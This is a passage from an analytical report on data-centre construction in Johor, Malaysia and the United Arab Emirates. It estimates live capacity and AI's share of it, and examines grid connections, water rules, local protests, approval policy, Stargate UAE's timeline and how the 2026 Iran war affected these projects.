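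Several other operators have large campuses at earlier stages. In mid-2024, Cushman & Wakefield listed three operators building first phases at Sedenak Tech Park, an industrial park near the town of Kulai: Princeton Digital Group (52 MW of a planned 150 MW), K2 (60 MW of 300 MW) and Yondr (24 MW of 300 MW). YTL Power, a Malaysian utility company, has since doubled the planned size of its Kulai campus from 600 MW to 1,200 MW, which Focus Malaysia attributes to demand from Western operators. AirTrunk, an Australian company, plans another 280 MW.

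The tenants are harder to identify than the operators. DC Byte's *Johor* describes a "build-to-suit" market, in which operators design sites for particular customers, such as ByteDance and Sea. This would help explain why so little space is vacant, since each hall has a customer before it opens. Sea is the main customer at YTL's campus, according to The Edge Singapore. Alibaba Cloud has launched a cloud region in Johor, a group of data centres from which it sells computing to other companies. But Epoch AI could not establish who owns the chips at DayOne's Nusajaya campus, even though it estimates they are worth billions of dollars.

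American cloud companies have so far been more prominent in the pipeline than among the known users of halls already operating. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) names Amazon and Microsoft among Johor's large investors, alongside Tencent and Alibaba. Knight Frank counted up to 600 MW in Microsoft's pipeline in mid-2025, the most of any company. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) still described Microsoft's Johor cloud region as planned. American companies may also rent space in other operators' halls without announcing it, so their current share could be larger than it appears.

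### How much of the capacity is for AI?

AI chips probably account for around 30% of Johor's live capacity in mid-2026, although this is a rough estimate. Johor's early data centres mostly did work other than AI. Epoch AI leaves out the three oldest buildings at Nusajaya because the next phase was reportedly the first in the region that could support large-scale AI computing. That phase had only 50 MW running at the end of 2024.

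Two figures suggest that AI has made up about two-fifths of the growth since then. Knight Frank attributed 39% of take-up in the first half of 2025 to AI, and the 190 MW in buildings 3 to 6 at Nusajaya is 38% of what Johor added that year. The close match is partly luck, and both figures may include some of the same halls. Adding the first 50 MW to 39% of the 709 MW that Johor added between the end of 2024 and mid-2026 gives about 330 MW for AI, or 30% of the total.

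AI's share of Johor's capacity could plausibly be between 20% and 40%. Nusajaya's 240 MW alone would be 22%, if Epoch AI is right that the campus is full of AI chips. If all the capacity that opened elsewhere in the first half of 2026 was also for AI, the share would be 41%. The true share could also be higher than Knight Frank's categories suggest, because they separate "social media" demand from "AI" demand, and a social media company can fill a hall with AI chips to recommend videos or train its own models.

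The share is almost certainly rising. If buildings 7 to 10 opened on schedule and nothing else in Johor did, the Nusajaya campus alone would now hold 35% of Johor's live capacity. Epoch AI estimates it would have the computing power of 584,000 H100s, a little over half as much as the Stargate site at Abilene. This estimate is less certain than the one for IT power because it also depends on which chips the buildings contain. The figures imply about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the first two buildings and 1,300 in the later ones, which fits Epoch AI's assumption that the campus has both older Nvidia H100s and newer B300s. If the tenant could get only H100s, the campus would have just over half the estimated computing power, but the buildings would look the same.

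## How did Johor get power and permits so quickly, and what now limits it?

Johor could add more than 1,000 MW in two and a half years largely because Peninsular Malaysia already had more power stations than it needed. TNB only had to connect the new sites, and in 2023 it promised to do that in one year instead of three or four. Permits were probably quick at first too, since Johor had no committee for vetting data centres until mid-2024. The tightest limit today is a shortage of substations where most companies want to build, and a shortage of gas-fired power stations could follow around 2030. Water rules and protests have so far changed how companies build in Johor more than how much they build.

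### From buying land to switching on

| Step | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying industrial land | Developer and landowner | No standard time |
| State and federal approval | State committees, the local council and a federal agency | No published time |
| Supply agreement and grid connection | TNB | 12 months, down from 36–48 |
| Construction and fit-out | Developer | 9–11 months for a building or phase |

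The connection times are TNB's own targets, and the construction time is Knight Frank's estimate. The last two steps can overlap.

Land became harder to find as Johor's industrial parks filled up. *Residents in Malaysia's Johor choke on dust, noise* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the parks were almost full by March 2026 and that developers were buying large plots elsewhere, some of them metres from houses. In Gelang Patah, the property company Tropicana sold 15.5 hectares to ZData, a Beijing-based operator, for RM240 million and 27.7 hectares to Japan's NTT for RM383 million.

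The developer also needs planning permission. Yong's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* describes five levels of vetting: an initial screening, a technical committee, the full state coordinating committee, the state planning committee and finally the local council. Reviewers check water and electricity use, environmental impact, fibre connections and cooling technology. At the federal level, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) evaluates and approves all new projects and expansions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia new data centre framework and GBI tool* (2025).

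Two projects give a rough idea of how long the whole process takes. Racks Central, a Singapore company, bought land near Pasir Gudang in October 2024 and March 2025 and planned to complete a 90 MW facility there in December 2026, 21 to 26 months later. Subtracting Knight Frank's construction time leaves 10 to 17 months for permits, design, site preparation and any waiting. ZData's project moved faster. Tropicana announced the land sale in October 2024, and by February 2026 the second phase of ZData's building needed little more than surfacing and internal fit-out, according to W.Media's *Johor data center to tackle dust pollution following protest*.

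The first wave of projects had fewer checks to pass. Johor already had about 230 MW live and 430 MW under construction when it set up its vetting committee in June 2024. Federal planning guidelines followed that November.

### The one-year connection

In August 2023 TNB launched the Green Lane Pathway, a fast-track scheme with a single office for data-centre investors, and promised to cut grid connection times from 36–48 months to 12 (TNB, 2023). Under the old timetable, a developer who finished a building in ten months would have waited at least two more years for power.

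TNB seems to have met the new target at least some of the time, though the evidence comes mostly from TNB. Its chief grid officer said in May 2026 that connections now took "as little as 12 months" and that TNB had delivered 33 projects under the scheme by March, according to Bernama's *TNB’s RM43 Bln Grid Modernisation Gears Up For Rapid Growth* (2026). SIEW's *Aligning data centre growth with Asia's energy transition* (2025), from an energy conference in Singapore, mentions a 265 MW project in Johor that took nine months. These times are best cases and don't show how long connections take on average.

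The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026) reports that TNB pledged in October 2026 to connect approved data centres within one year. The target is no faster than the one from 2023, but that was a best case, while the new one would be a commitment to every approved site. If the year starts only when a supply agreement is signed, a developer could still wait a long time before then.

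TNB also protects itself against operators who book more power than they use. For their first five years, all data centres must pay for the power they contract, whether or not they use it (known as take-or-pay terms). This lets TNB recover its whole investment, according to the stockbroker RHB Research in The Star's *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth* (2026).

According to W.Media, the supply agreements instead require operators to pay the RM8.50 monthly charge on any shortfall below 85%, for four years. On those terms, an operator that asked for 100 MW and used 40 MW would pay about RM4.6 million a year. The 51 projects Johor had approved by November 2025 average RM3.6 billion in investment, so a year's charge would be about 0.1% of the average project's cost. That is probably too little to stop a company from booking extra power for a site it might expand.

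### Why the bottleneck moved to substations

A utility can connect a large customer within a year only if the generating capacity already exists, because power stations take much longer to build than connections. Malaysia had that capacity. AMRO cites a TNB projection that Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity would exceed peak demand by 28–36% between 2024 and 2030. The International Energy Agency recommends a margin of 20–35%.

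Johor has about 6.8 GW of generating capacity and only 2.6 GW of demand, according to *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035*, a June 2026 release from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Its power stations also supply the rest of Peninsular Malaysia, so not all of the 4.2 GW difference is spare.

Wood Mackenzie thinks the main constraint is now the electricity network. Transmission and distribution lines across Johor run at only about 30% of capacity, but data centres cluster around Sedenak and Nusajaya, and the state is short of 132-kilovolt intake substations. Alvin Tan, an analyst at the firm, says Johor has power to offer, but increasingly not where developers want it.

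A large site can get around this by connecting at 275 kilovolts through its own substation. TNB is also concentrating its investment in a few growth areas, including Johor, as part of a RM43 billion grid programme for 2025–2027. Building somewhere less crowded is not easy, because the site may lack adequate utilities. Johor turned down some applications for this reason in 2024, according to Malay Mail (2024).

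Some operators are considering their own power stations. In September 2026 DayOne said it would explore up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation with TNB's power-station subsidiary, though this would be at a new site in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, rather than in Johor.

### Contracts far ahead of use

By March 2026, TNB was supplying 36 data centres with a total maximum demand of 4.5 GW, and another 23 projects with 3.8 GW were under construction, according to an energy ministry answer in Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026). The load was 1.05 GW, or 13% of the combined 8.3 GW.

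Most of this gap comes from halls that companies haven't built yet. RHB Research reports that 68% of the contracted capacity is in Johor, which would be about 5.6 GW. If every hall live there in mid-2026 ran at full load with a PUE of 1.4, Johor's data centres would draw only about 1.55 GW. Wood Mackenzie puts Johor's maximum demand lower, at 3.8 GW, perhaps because it used earlier data. Even that is about two and a half times what the live halls could use.

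Wood Mackenzie also gives a rare estimate of Johor's own data-centre load, which it puts at about 24% of the state's electricity use. That is roughly 620 MW if the state's demand is 2.6 GW. At a PUE of 1.4, the computing equipment would be using about 445 MW, half of Johor's live capacity at the end of 2025. These megawatt figures are rough because the 24% and the 2.6 GW may not refer to the same date.

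Official forecasts put data centres' electricity use in Malaysia at about seven times its current level by 2035. Ikram and Achariam (2026), in *Data centres to guzzle one-third of Malaysia's electricity by 2035*, report ministry figures of 10,544 gigawatt-hours a year now and 73,274 by 2035. Average load would rise from 1.2 GW to 8.4 GW, and the increase would account for almost three-quarters of all growth in electricity demand. The 2035 load is nearly the same as the 8.3 GW in today's contracts, so operators would have to use those contracts in full or, more plausibly, sign many more and use only part of the contracted capacity.

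Wood Mackenzie forecasts that data centres will account for 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035, which implies much slower growth than the ministry's forecast. If the rest of the state's demand rose by half, from about 2 GW to 3 GW, a 40% share would mean about 2 GW for data centres. Under the ministry's forecast, Johor's data centres would need more than 4 GW even if they made up only half of the national data-centre load. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless most of the growth happens in other states or Johor's homes and factories also use far more power.

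### When could generation run short?

Data centres accounted for a record 9.3% of power consumption in August 2026, compared with an average of 7% for the year. AsiaOne reports that the head of Malaysia's Energy Commission blamed hot weather, which makes cooling systems work harder. Part of the jump was therefore temporary, though new data halls probably contributed. The heat also left hydroelectric dams very low, which put pressure on supply.

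No new gas-fired plant will open in 2026 or 2027, and the commission plans to "optimise" existing plants in the meantime. The economy minister wants 9 GW of extra gas-fired capacity by 2032, but it also has to replace coal plants as they close. In Johor alone, 2.1 GW of coal-fired capacity is due to retire in the mid-2030s. A government tender for 6 to 8 GW of gas-fired capacity closed in July. Companies also plan up to 4 GW of solar panels with batteries in eastern Johor, but Wood Mackenzie expects the new supply to bring relief only from 2031.

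TNB plans to add 11.8 GW of generation by 2033 and retire 6.6 GW, a net gain of 5.2 GW. Its managers told RHB Research that this would keep a comfortable reserve. But the energy ministry expects peak demand to rise from 21.3 GW in 2026 to 33.5 GW in 2035. A steady rise would add about 9.5 GW by 2033. Other companies' power stations and the existing surplus would have to cover the 4 GW or so beyond TNB's net gain.

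*Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports that officials gave an assurance in late November that power supply would be sufficient for the next two years. Gary Goh of Sprint DC Consulting, an industry adviser, told Reuters that the rise in demand is "entirely within grid planning parameters". Both could well be right about the next two years, but the country could still run short of power around 2030, particularly if the new gas plants are late.

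Higher electricity prices have not visibly slowed construction. Malaysia had the lowest average electricity tariff among Southeast Asia's five main economies in 2024, but AMRO estimates that a July 2025 revision could raise data centres' bills by 10–14%. Johor still added about 549 MW in the following year, although companies had committed to most of that before the change. The government is also considering a carbon price and higher water tariffs for data centres.

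### Water

Johor has approved 21 million litres of treated water a day for 19 data centres, which had asked for 73 million. Chief minister Onn Hafiz Ghazi gave these figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026) and said the approved amount is about 1% of the state's production.

As of 2024, the national water regulator had approved 142 million of the 808 million litres a day that applicants in Johor, Selangor and Negeri Sembilan had requested, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. The requests may have been inflated, so the cut may be less severe than it looks.

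AMRO estimates that 100 MW of data-centre capacity needs about 4.2 million litres of water a day. At that rate, 21 million litres a day would cool about 500 MW, less than half of the capacity Johor already has in operation. The rest has to use recycled water or cooling systems that need less water. In Bernama's *Johor Data Centre Projects To Undergo Rigorous Assessment Before Approval* (2026), a state official names Bridge Data Centres and Computility Technology as two companies that use treated sewage water.

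Johor's formal limit on water efficiency is not very strict. It allows a water usage effectiveness of 1.8, or 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. Under that limit, a 100 MW site running at full load could use 4.3 million litres a day, slightly more than AMRO's typical figure. The same official said that direct-to-chip liquid cooling can cut the ratio to between 0.05 and 0.2. He also said that a site below the limit could still fail if its area lacked water. This second test probably does more to limit water use.

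The state's best-known water rule makes less sense because it relies on a rating that doesn't measure water use. In November 2025 Johor stopped approving "Tier 1 and Tier 2" data centres, which officials said could use 50 million litres a day, compared with about 200,000 for Tier 3 and Tier 4 sites, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025). But tiers rate how well a site keeps running when equipment fails or needs maintenance. At Johor's own limit on water use, a site would need almost 1,160 MW of running computers to use 50 million litres a day, more than the whole state had live in mid-2026. The ban probably affects few large projects, since their operators generally want the reliability of Tier 3.

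### The protests of 2026

In February 2026 more than 50 people protested outside ZData's construction site in Gelang Patah. The South China Morning Post's *Malaysia's data centre boom faces backlash* describes this as the country's first public protest against the data-centre boom. The protesters said they represented nearly 1,000 residents of four housing estates and wanted an end to the dust and compensation for any harm to their health. Residents also told Mustaffa about noise at night, children with coughs and skin allergies, and falling water pressure.

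| Complaint | Developers' replies | Officials' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust and noise | ZData says its site is "highly unlikely" to be the source. Tropicana denies that its idle land contributes. | Local authorities stopped ZData's work for 14 days in August 2025 and have held meetings with residents. |
| Water | ZData says it uses only reclaimed water. NTT plans closed-circuit cooling. | The chief minister denies that data centres will disrupt supply. |
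| Electricity | Bridge says solar provides more than half of its power in Johor. ZData is finalising a renewable energy contract. | The prime minister says supply is enough for existing and planned projects. |
| Lack of consultation | Racks Central's project director says he is in contact with the village chief and that a study of health and environmental effects is under way. | A state assemblyman concedes that the government should have consulted residents. |

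*ZDATA Technologies responds to protests of AI datacentre in Johor* reports that the company blamed dust on work on neighbouring plots. That is plausible for early 2026, when ZData's building was nearly finished and Tropicana was still moving earth nearby. It is less convincing for August 2025, when the authorities found that ZData had breached construction rules. A company representative also said in Free Malaysia Today's *Gelang Patah data centre allays dust, water concerns* (2026) that there would be "no competition" with residents' water supply. If ZData uses only reclaimed water, the centre is unlikely to be causing the low water pressure in nearby homes.

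The assemblyman's admission in *‘Lesson’ for Malaysia’s Johor* (Mustaffa, 2026) is the clearest concession from the state's side. Johor's guidelines require a buffer of only 50 metres between a data centre and the nearest housing estate, and critics told Mustaffa that involving residents in approvals appears to be optional.

Protest has had a more visible effect in Selangor, where a developer withdrew its application for a site in Kota Damansara in August after environmental and community concerns, according to Malaysiakini's *Ramanan* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026) advises developers to allow for opposition in their timetables. AsiaOne reports that JLL estimates 57% of projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, and that residents' objections were one of several causes.

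### Approval policy in late 2026

Johor is still approving data centres but has become more selective. Between June and November 2024 it refused four of 14 applications. By November 2025 it had approved 51 projects. Of these, 17 were operating, 11 were under construction and 23 had not been started. New sites must be in designated industrial zones, and developers must show where their electricity will come from. Approval increasingly requires renewable energy. By June 2025 companies had signed contracts for 1.3 GW of renewable power under a federal scheme, all of it for data centres in Johor.

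The chief minister said in November 2026 that the state judges each project against what local infrastructure can support (Berita Harian, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*, 2026). That leaves a lot to officials' discretion. Mohd Fadhil Md Din of Universiti Teknologi Malaysia has called for firmer rules, including a megawatt limit for each district and compulsory use of recycled water.

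Federal policy favours AI data centres. According to *Approvals for new non-AI data centres halted, says PM*, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament in February 2026 that the government had stopped approving data centres unrelated to AI. W.Media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers* (2026) quotes him in milder terms, saying that the government had "limited" such approvals over the past one to two years and that projects bringing advanced technology and AI are "easily approved". The policy may save little power or water, because AI sites tend to use more of both.

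The trade ministry is also considering a law to monitor how data centres operate and which chips they use, partly because of concern over American export rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

These limits fall short of a moratorium like Singapore's. A federal task force set up in February 2025 had approved 27 projects worth RM226 billion by October 2026, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion* reports that in December the trade ministry counted 60 approved projects on the peninsula, with four operating, 13 under construction and 43 still in planning. The ministry's count must leave out many older sites, since it lists only four as operating and TNB alone supplies 36. With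 43 approved projects still to be started, construction could continue for years even if the government stopped approving new ones.

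## How much has the United Arab Emirates built, and how quickly?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) probably had between 400 and 550 MW of live capacity in late 2026. This capacity is in dozens of sites, most of which belong to Khazna, an operator with close ties to the state. None of it was at the much larger 5 GW campus that Donald Trump and the UAE's president unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Contractors finished that campus's first two buildings, with space for 200 MW, in December 2026, but engineers had only begun to test them.

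### Live capacity since 2023

Knight Frank's *MENA Region Data Centre Market Report* gives the most detailed early count. The report is undated but lists a site due to open in the third quarter of 2023, so the figures are probably from the first half of that year. Abu Dhabi then had 128 MW live and Dubai 80 MW, with another 175 MW under construction between them. Khazna owned 87 MW of the live capacity and 140 MW of what was under construction.

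Later estimates differ. Knight Frank estimated that the whole country had passed 376 MW by about mid-2025, with another 19 MW due that year, according to Technical Review Middle East. Cushman & Wakefield Core, the UAE affiliate of a rival firm, put the 2025 total lower, at "more than 250 MW". In January 2026, Knight Frank put the 2025 figure for Abu Dhabi alone at 434 MW.

The figures for Khazna differ even more. Barakat (2025), an analyst at the data firm S&P Global, says it has over 360 MW in operation, while another company profile from the same firm, S&P Global (2025), gives 160 MW. In October 2025 Khazna's technology chief said it ran about 250 MW and was building another 400 MW. Zawya (2025) reported the sum, 650 MW, as "total operational capacity".

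| Date | UAE, live MW | Khazna, live MW | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 208 | 87 | Knight Frank |
| Mid-2025 | over 376 | – | Knight Frank, in Technical Review Middle East |
| 2025 | over 250 | – | Cushman & Wakefield Core |
| October 2025 | – | about 250 | Khazna, in Zawya |
| October 2025 | – | over 360 | Barakat |
| 2025, probably year-end | 434 in Abu Dhabi alone | – | Knight Frank |

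The most believable pair of figures for mid-2025 is 376 MW for the country and 250 MW for Khazna, because both fit what was under construction two years earlier. If everything on Knight Frank's 2023 list had opened and nothing else had, the UAE would have had 383 MW and Khazna 227 MW. Knight Frank also listed 15 MW under Etisalat, the telecoms company now called e&, although Khazna had agreed in 2021 to take over its data centres. Counting that 15 MW as Khazna's brings its total to 242 MW.

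Electricity use also suggests that 250 MW is too low for the whole country. Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* estimates that data centres used 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, an average load of about 340 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, the computing equipment would have averaged 245 MW, so 250 MW of IT capacity would have had to run at almost full capacity all year. If the equipment ran at 50–80% of capacity, the country had about 300 to 490 MW of IT capacity. This check is weaker if Wood Mackenzie calculated its estimate from capacity counts.

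By Knight Frank's national counts, the UAE added about 84 MW a year between 2023 and mid-2025 and doubled its capacity in around 28 months. Johor was adding more than 84 MW every six months.

Growth may have sped up in late 2025. If Abu Dhabi really had 434 MW and Dubai still had at least 80 MW, the national total was over 510 MW. Cushman & Wakefield expected 150 MW to open in Abu Dhabi by the end of the year, which would explain the jump. But Knight Frank had expected only 19 MW, so Knight Frank may instead have changed what it counts.

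Operators probably added little in the first half of 2026. In *EMEA data centre mid-year 2026 report*, an analysis for JLL, Thorpe (2026) found that the war with Iran had stalled major completions across the Middle East for six months. MEED, a Middle East business publication, reported that two Khazna buildings in Abu Dhabi with a combined 60 MW were due in August and December. Knight Frank's forecast of 798 MW in Abu Dhabi by the end of 2026 now looks far too high, because 200 MW of the expected increase was at the new campus.

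### Khazna's share of the market

Khazna started in 2012 with money from Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. It is now part of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company in which Mubadala has a minority stake. Khazna's portfolio grew from three data centres to 12 through the deal with e&, and had reached 25 by October 2025.

Khazna had 42% of the UAE's live capacity in 2023 by Knight Frank's count, or 49% with the former e& sites. For 2025, MEED put its share at 73% and EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, put it at 74%. EnterpriseAM also reported a Cushman & Wakefield estimate of only "over half". The 250 MW and 376 MW figures imply two-thirds. Whichever figure is right, Khazna's construction schedule largely determines how fast the country's capacity grows.

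That schedule slipped well before the war. Khazna's AUH6 site in Abu Dhabi was due in the third quarter of 2023 but opened in February 2024. In 2024 Khazna said a 30 MW site in Mafraq, also in Abu Dhabi, would be running by mid-2026, according to Zawya. By April 2025 the date had moved to December 2026. Its 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman slipped by more than a year, also to December 2026.

### Stargate UAE's first 200 MW

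The campus would be much larger than anything Khazna had built. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) promised 5 GW for American cloud companies and other large customers, about 13 times the country's live capacity at the time. Two years earlier, Knight Frank had found no projects in Abu Dhabi's pipeline beyond 2025.

Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the campus. Khazna is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and OpenAI will be the main user. It will open in stages, starting with two 100 MW buildings.

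| Date | Step | Live MW |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | The two presidents unveil the campus | 0 |
| 9 June 2025 | Land clearing starts for two buildings | 0 |
| 16 November 2025 | Both buildings are partly built, with no clear sign of others | 0 |
| December 2026 | Khazna reports both buildings finished and begins commissioning | 0 |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the May event as "breaking ground" on the 1 GW data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* reports that land clearing started more than three weeks later and finds evidence of only the first two buildings.

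By December 2025 the site had more than 5,000 workers, and contractors had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, told a conference that the 200 MW first phase would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By June 2026 the expected date had moved to the end of the year (TradeArabia, 2026, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*).

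*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings were complete. The report came 18 months after land clearing began and just over two months after the target quarter ended. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling systems before customers rely on them.

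Although the building is finished, its 200 MW counts as pipeline rather than live capacity until the tests are done. The operator also has to install the AI chips, which need American export licences.

Epoch AI projected that the two buildings would be operational on 1 December 2026. In the November 2025 image they looked three to six months behind the Ajman building, but they were going up faster. Khazna had promised Ajman for December 2026, so Epoch AI expected both sites to be ready at about the same time. The projected date was almost exactly right for the end of construction but too early for operation. At Nusajaya, Epoch AI allowed three months between the two, which would make these buildings operational in about March 2027.

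The opening will have a large effect on the national total. Stargate UAE's first stage, Ajman and the two smaller Abu Dhabi sites add up to 360 MW, equal to at least 65% of what the country had running in late 2026. They make up most of the 400 MW that Khazna said in October 2025 it was building.

### When could the full gigawatt run?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach its full 1 GW in January 2028. It assumed that another eight 100 MW buildings would each take a year and a half, like the first two. If contractors had started all eight in December 2025, the site would have reached 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI added a few months because it thought contractors would more likely start the buildings over several months, as at Abilene.

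That estimate now looks about a year too early. Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase in December 2026, so the other eight buildings probably started at least a year later than in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Moving the rest of the schedule back by the same amount gives early 2029, or somewhat later once commissioning is included. The date could be earlier if some foundations are already in place, which outsiders may have missed because the last satellite image Epoch AI lists is more than a year old.

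G42's own forecast is similar. In October 2025 it said it expected to finish all of Stargate UAE in three years, which would be October 2028. Varghese nevertheless described the full timeline as unconfirmed in *New update on Stargate UAE*.

Capacity that opens later would probably provide more computing power for the same electricity. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s and the full 1,000 MW site to hold the equivalent of 2,021,000. The last 800 MW would therefore have about 75% more computing power per megawatt than the first 200 MW, presumably because Epoch AI assumes newer chips.

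### How the state speeds up construction

The UAE's main advantage is that its government controls or influences almost everything a developer needs. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Khazna built its Mafraq site on government-owned land under a long lease from the state's investment office. Cushman & Wakefield also lists fast-track approvals and a zero rate of value-added tax on most data-centre activities.

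Power planning is just as centralised. One state company, Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), forecasts Abu Dhabi's demand, buys the new generation and decides which plants run. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, argues that this lets the emirate adjust quickly when demand changes. It cites a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra that a state-linked company is building on an accelerated schedule to supply data centres. EWEC has agreed to buy the plant's power for 24 years, so the builder does not have to wait for data centres to sign up. Zawya reports that another part of the same group is building the grid links to the data centres.

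Karen Young, an energy researcher at Columbia University, told MEED that other markets would find this hard to replicate (*AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector*, 2025).

Centralisation also makes operators depend on the state utility unless they generate power on site or get it through a direct connection. Wood Mackenzie says that UAE rules don't let them sign long contracts with independent solar or wind developers, as cloud companies can in the United States.

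Khazna saves time on the buildings by repeating a standard design. Barakat describes data halls made of modular pods, mostly 2 to 3 MW each. Contractors can make much of the equipment for such pods off site and add the pods one at a time.

These advantages haven't made projects as fast as some accounts suggest. Cushman & Wakefield wrote in 2025 that several Emirati projects were likely to open within a year of their announcement. Even with the government's full support, Stargate UAE's first two buildings took almost 19 months from announcement to the end of construction. The Ajman project took about 26 months.

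### Can the grid supply 5 GW?

Abu Dhabi can probably power Stargate UAE, but it would need several more large power stations for the whole campus. The table is based on the assumptions that the announced sizes refer to IT power and that PUE is 1.4.

| | Power with cooling, GW | Electricity if it ran at full load all year, TWh | Share of UAE demand in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 0.28 | 2.5 | 1% |
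| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 1.4 | 12 | 7% |
| Full campus, 5 GW | 7.0 | 61 | 35% |

If the 5 GW includes cooling, the campus would use 44 TWh a year, or 25% of national demand. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) probably assumes this, since it says the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of current demand.

Two projects in a $9.8 billion programme that Abu Dhabi announced in April 2025 would cover the first gigawatt. One is the Al Dhafra gas plant. The other combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a steady 1 GW day and night. Full batteries could supply that for 19 hours, enough to last until the sun is high again. The solar project's financing closed in June 2026, about a year late, but The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026) still gives a 2027 start date.

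The other four gigawatts are harder to supply. In 2023, before the campus was announced, EWEC expected peak demand on its system to rise from 16.4 GW in 2022 to 24.3 GW in 2030, according to MEES (2023), an energy newsletter. Adding 7 GW for the campus would bring the peak to about 31 GW. Abu Dhabi has 25 GW of generating capacity today, and some of that is solar, which produces nothing at night.

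EWEC plans two larger gas plants, Taweelah C (2.5 GW) and Al Nouf (3.3 GW). With those and the two projects already under way, the emirate would have roughly 33 GW, which would leave almost no reserve even if no old plant closed.

The gas plants are also running late. In April 2025 MEED expected EWEC to award the contract for one of them, Taweelah C, that year. Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), energy lawyers writing in the Chambers guide, still describe it as a plant EWEC "may be planning". Expanding the Barakah nuclear plant, whose existing reactors provide 21% of the UAE's electricity, would take much longer.

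Solar will help, though mostly by saving gas during the day. *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (Rahman, 2025) reports a forecast that would require a large increase from the 6.8 GW of renewables the UAE had at the end of 2024.

Wood Mackenzie seems to assume that the UAE will build only a small part of the campus this decade. It forecasts that the country's data centres will use a little over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. The first 200 MW and Ajman would account for nearly all of that increase if they ran at 60–80% of capacity. Stargate UAE alone would use 7 to 10 TWh at full size. Wood Mackenzie may have overlooked most of the project, because it confuses Stargate UAE with an earlier investment, describing it as a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and G42. Hundt and colleagues note that demand could be far higher than Wood Mackenzie expects and that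 the country might then need more gas turbines.

The full 5 GW is unlikely before the early 2030s. Knight Frank expects the whole Middle East and North Africa to have only about 5 GW by the end of the decade, although developers had announced more than 14 GW in 18 months.

### What the war changed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

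The UAE probably lost little capacity directly. Amazon had 48 MW live across Abu Dhabi and Dubai in 2023, so losing two sites would have cut the national total by perhaps a tenth, unless the company had expanded a lot since. An official at Abu Dhabi's energy department told The National that the fighting had not damaged the emirate's power and water plants or interrupted supply.

The war may have delayed Stargate UAE by a few months. State-backed companies kept building after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. After the war began, the expected date moved from the third quarter to the end of the year. But Khazna had missed several earlier dates before the war, and Epoch AI estimated December 2026 by comparing the buildings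 with Ajman, without mentioning the war.

The larger effect could be on the remaining 4 GW. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target, in a video that also revealed its location near an air base that hosts American troops. In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country, instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Stargate UAE would stay where it is, with some extra protection from air attack.

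Officials were also considering building some data centres underground and putting the most sensitive ones, such as those for military data, inside mountains in the north and north-east. Other likely measures included drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review to meet the security standards for critical infrastructure of this size. This statement is consistent with a redesign, because the first buildings could be on schedule while officials redesign the rest. OpenAI also reported "good progress". Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect costs and timing.

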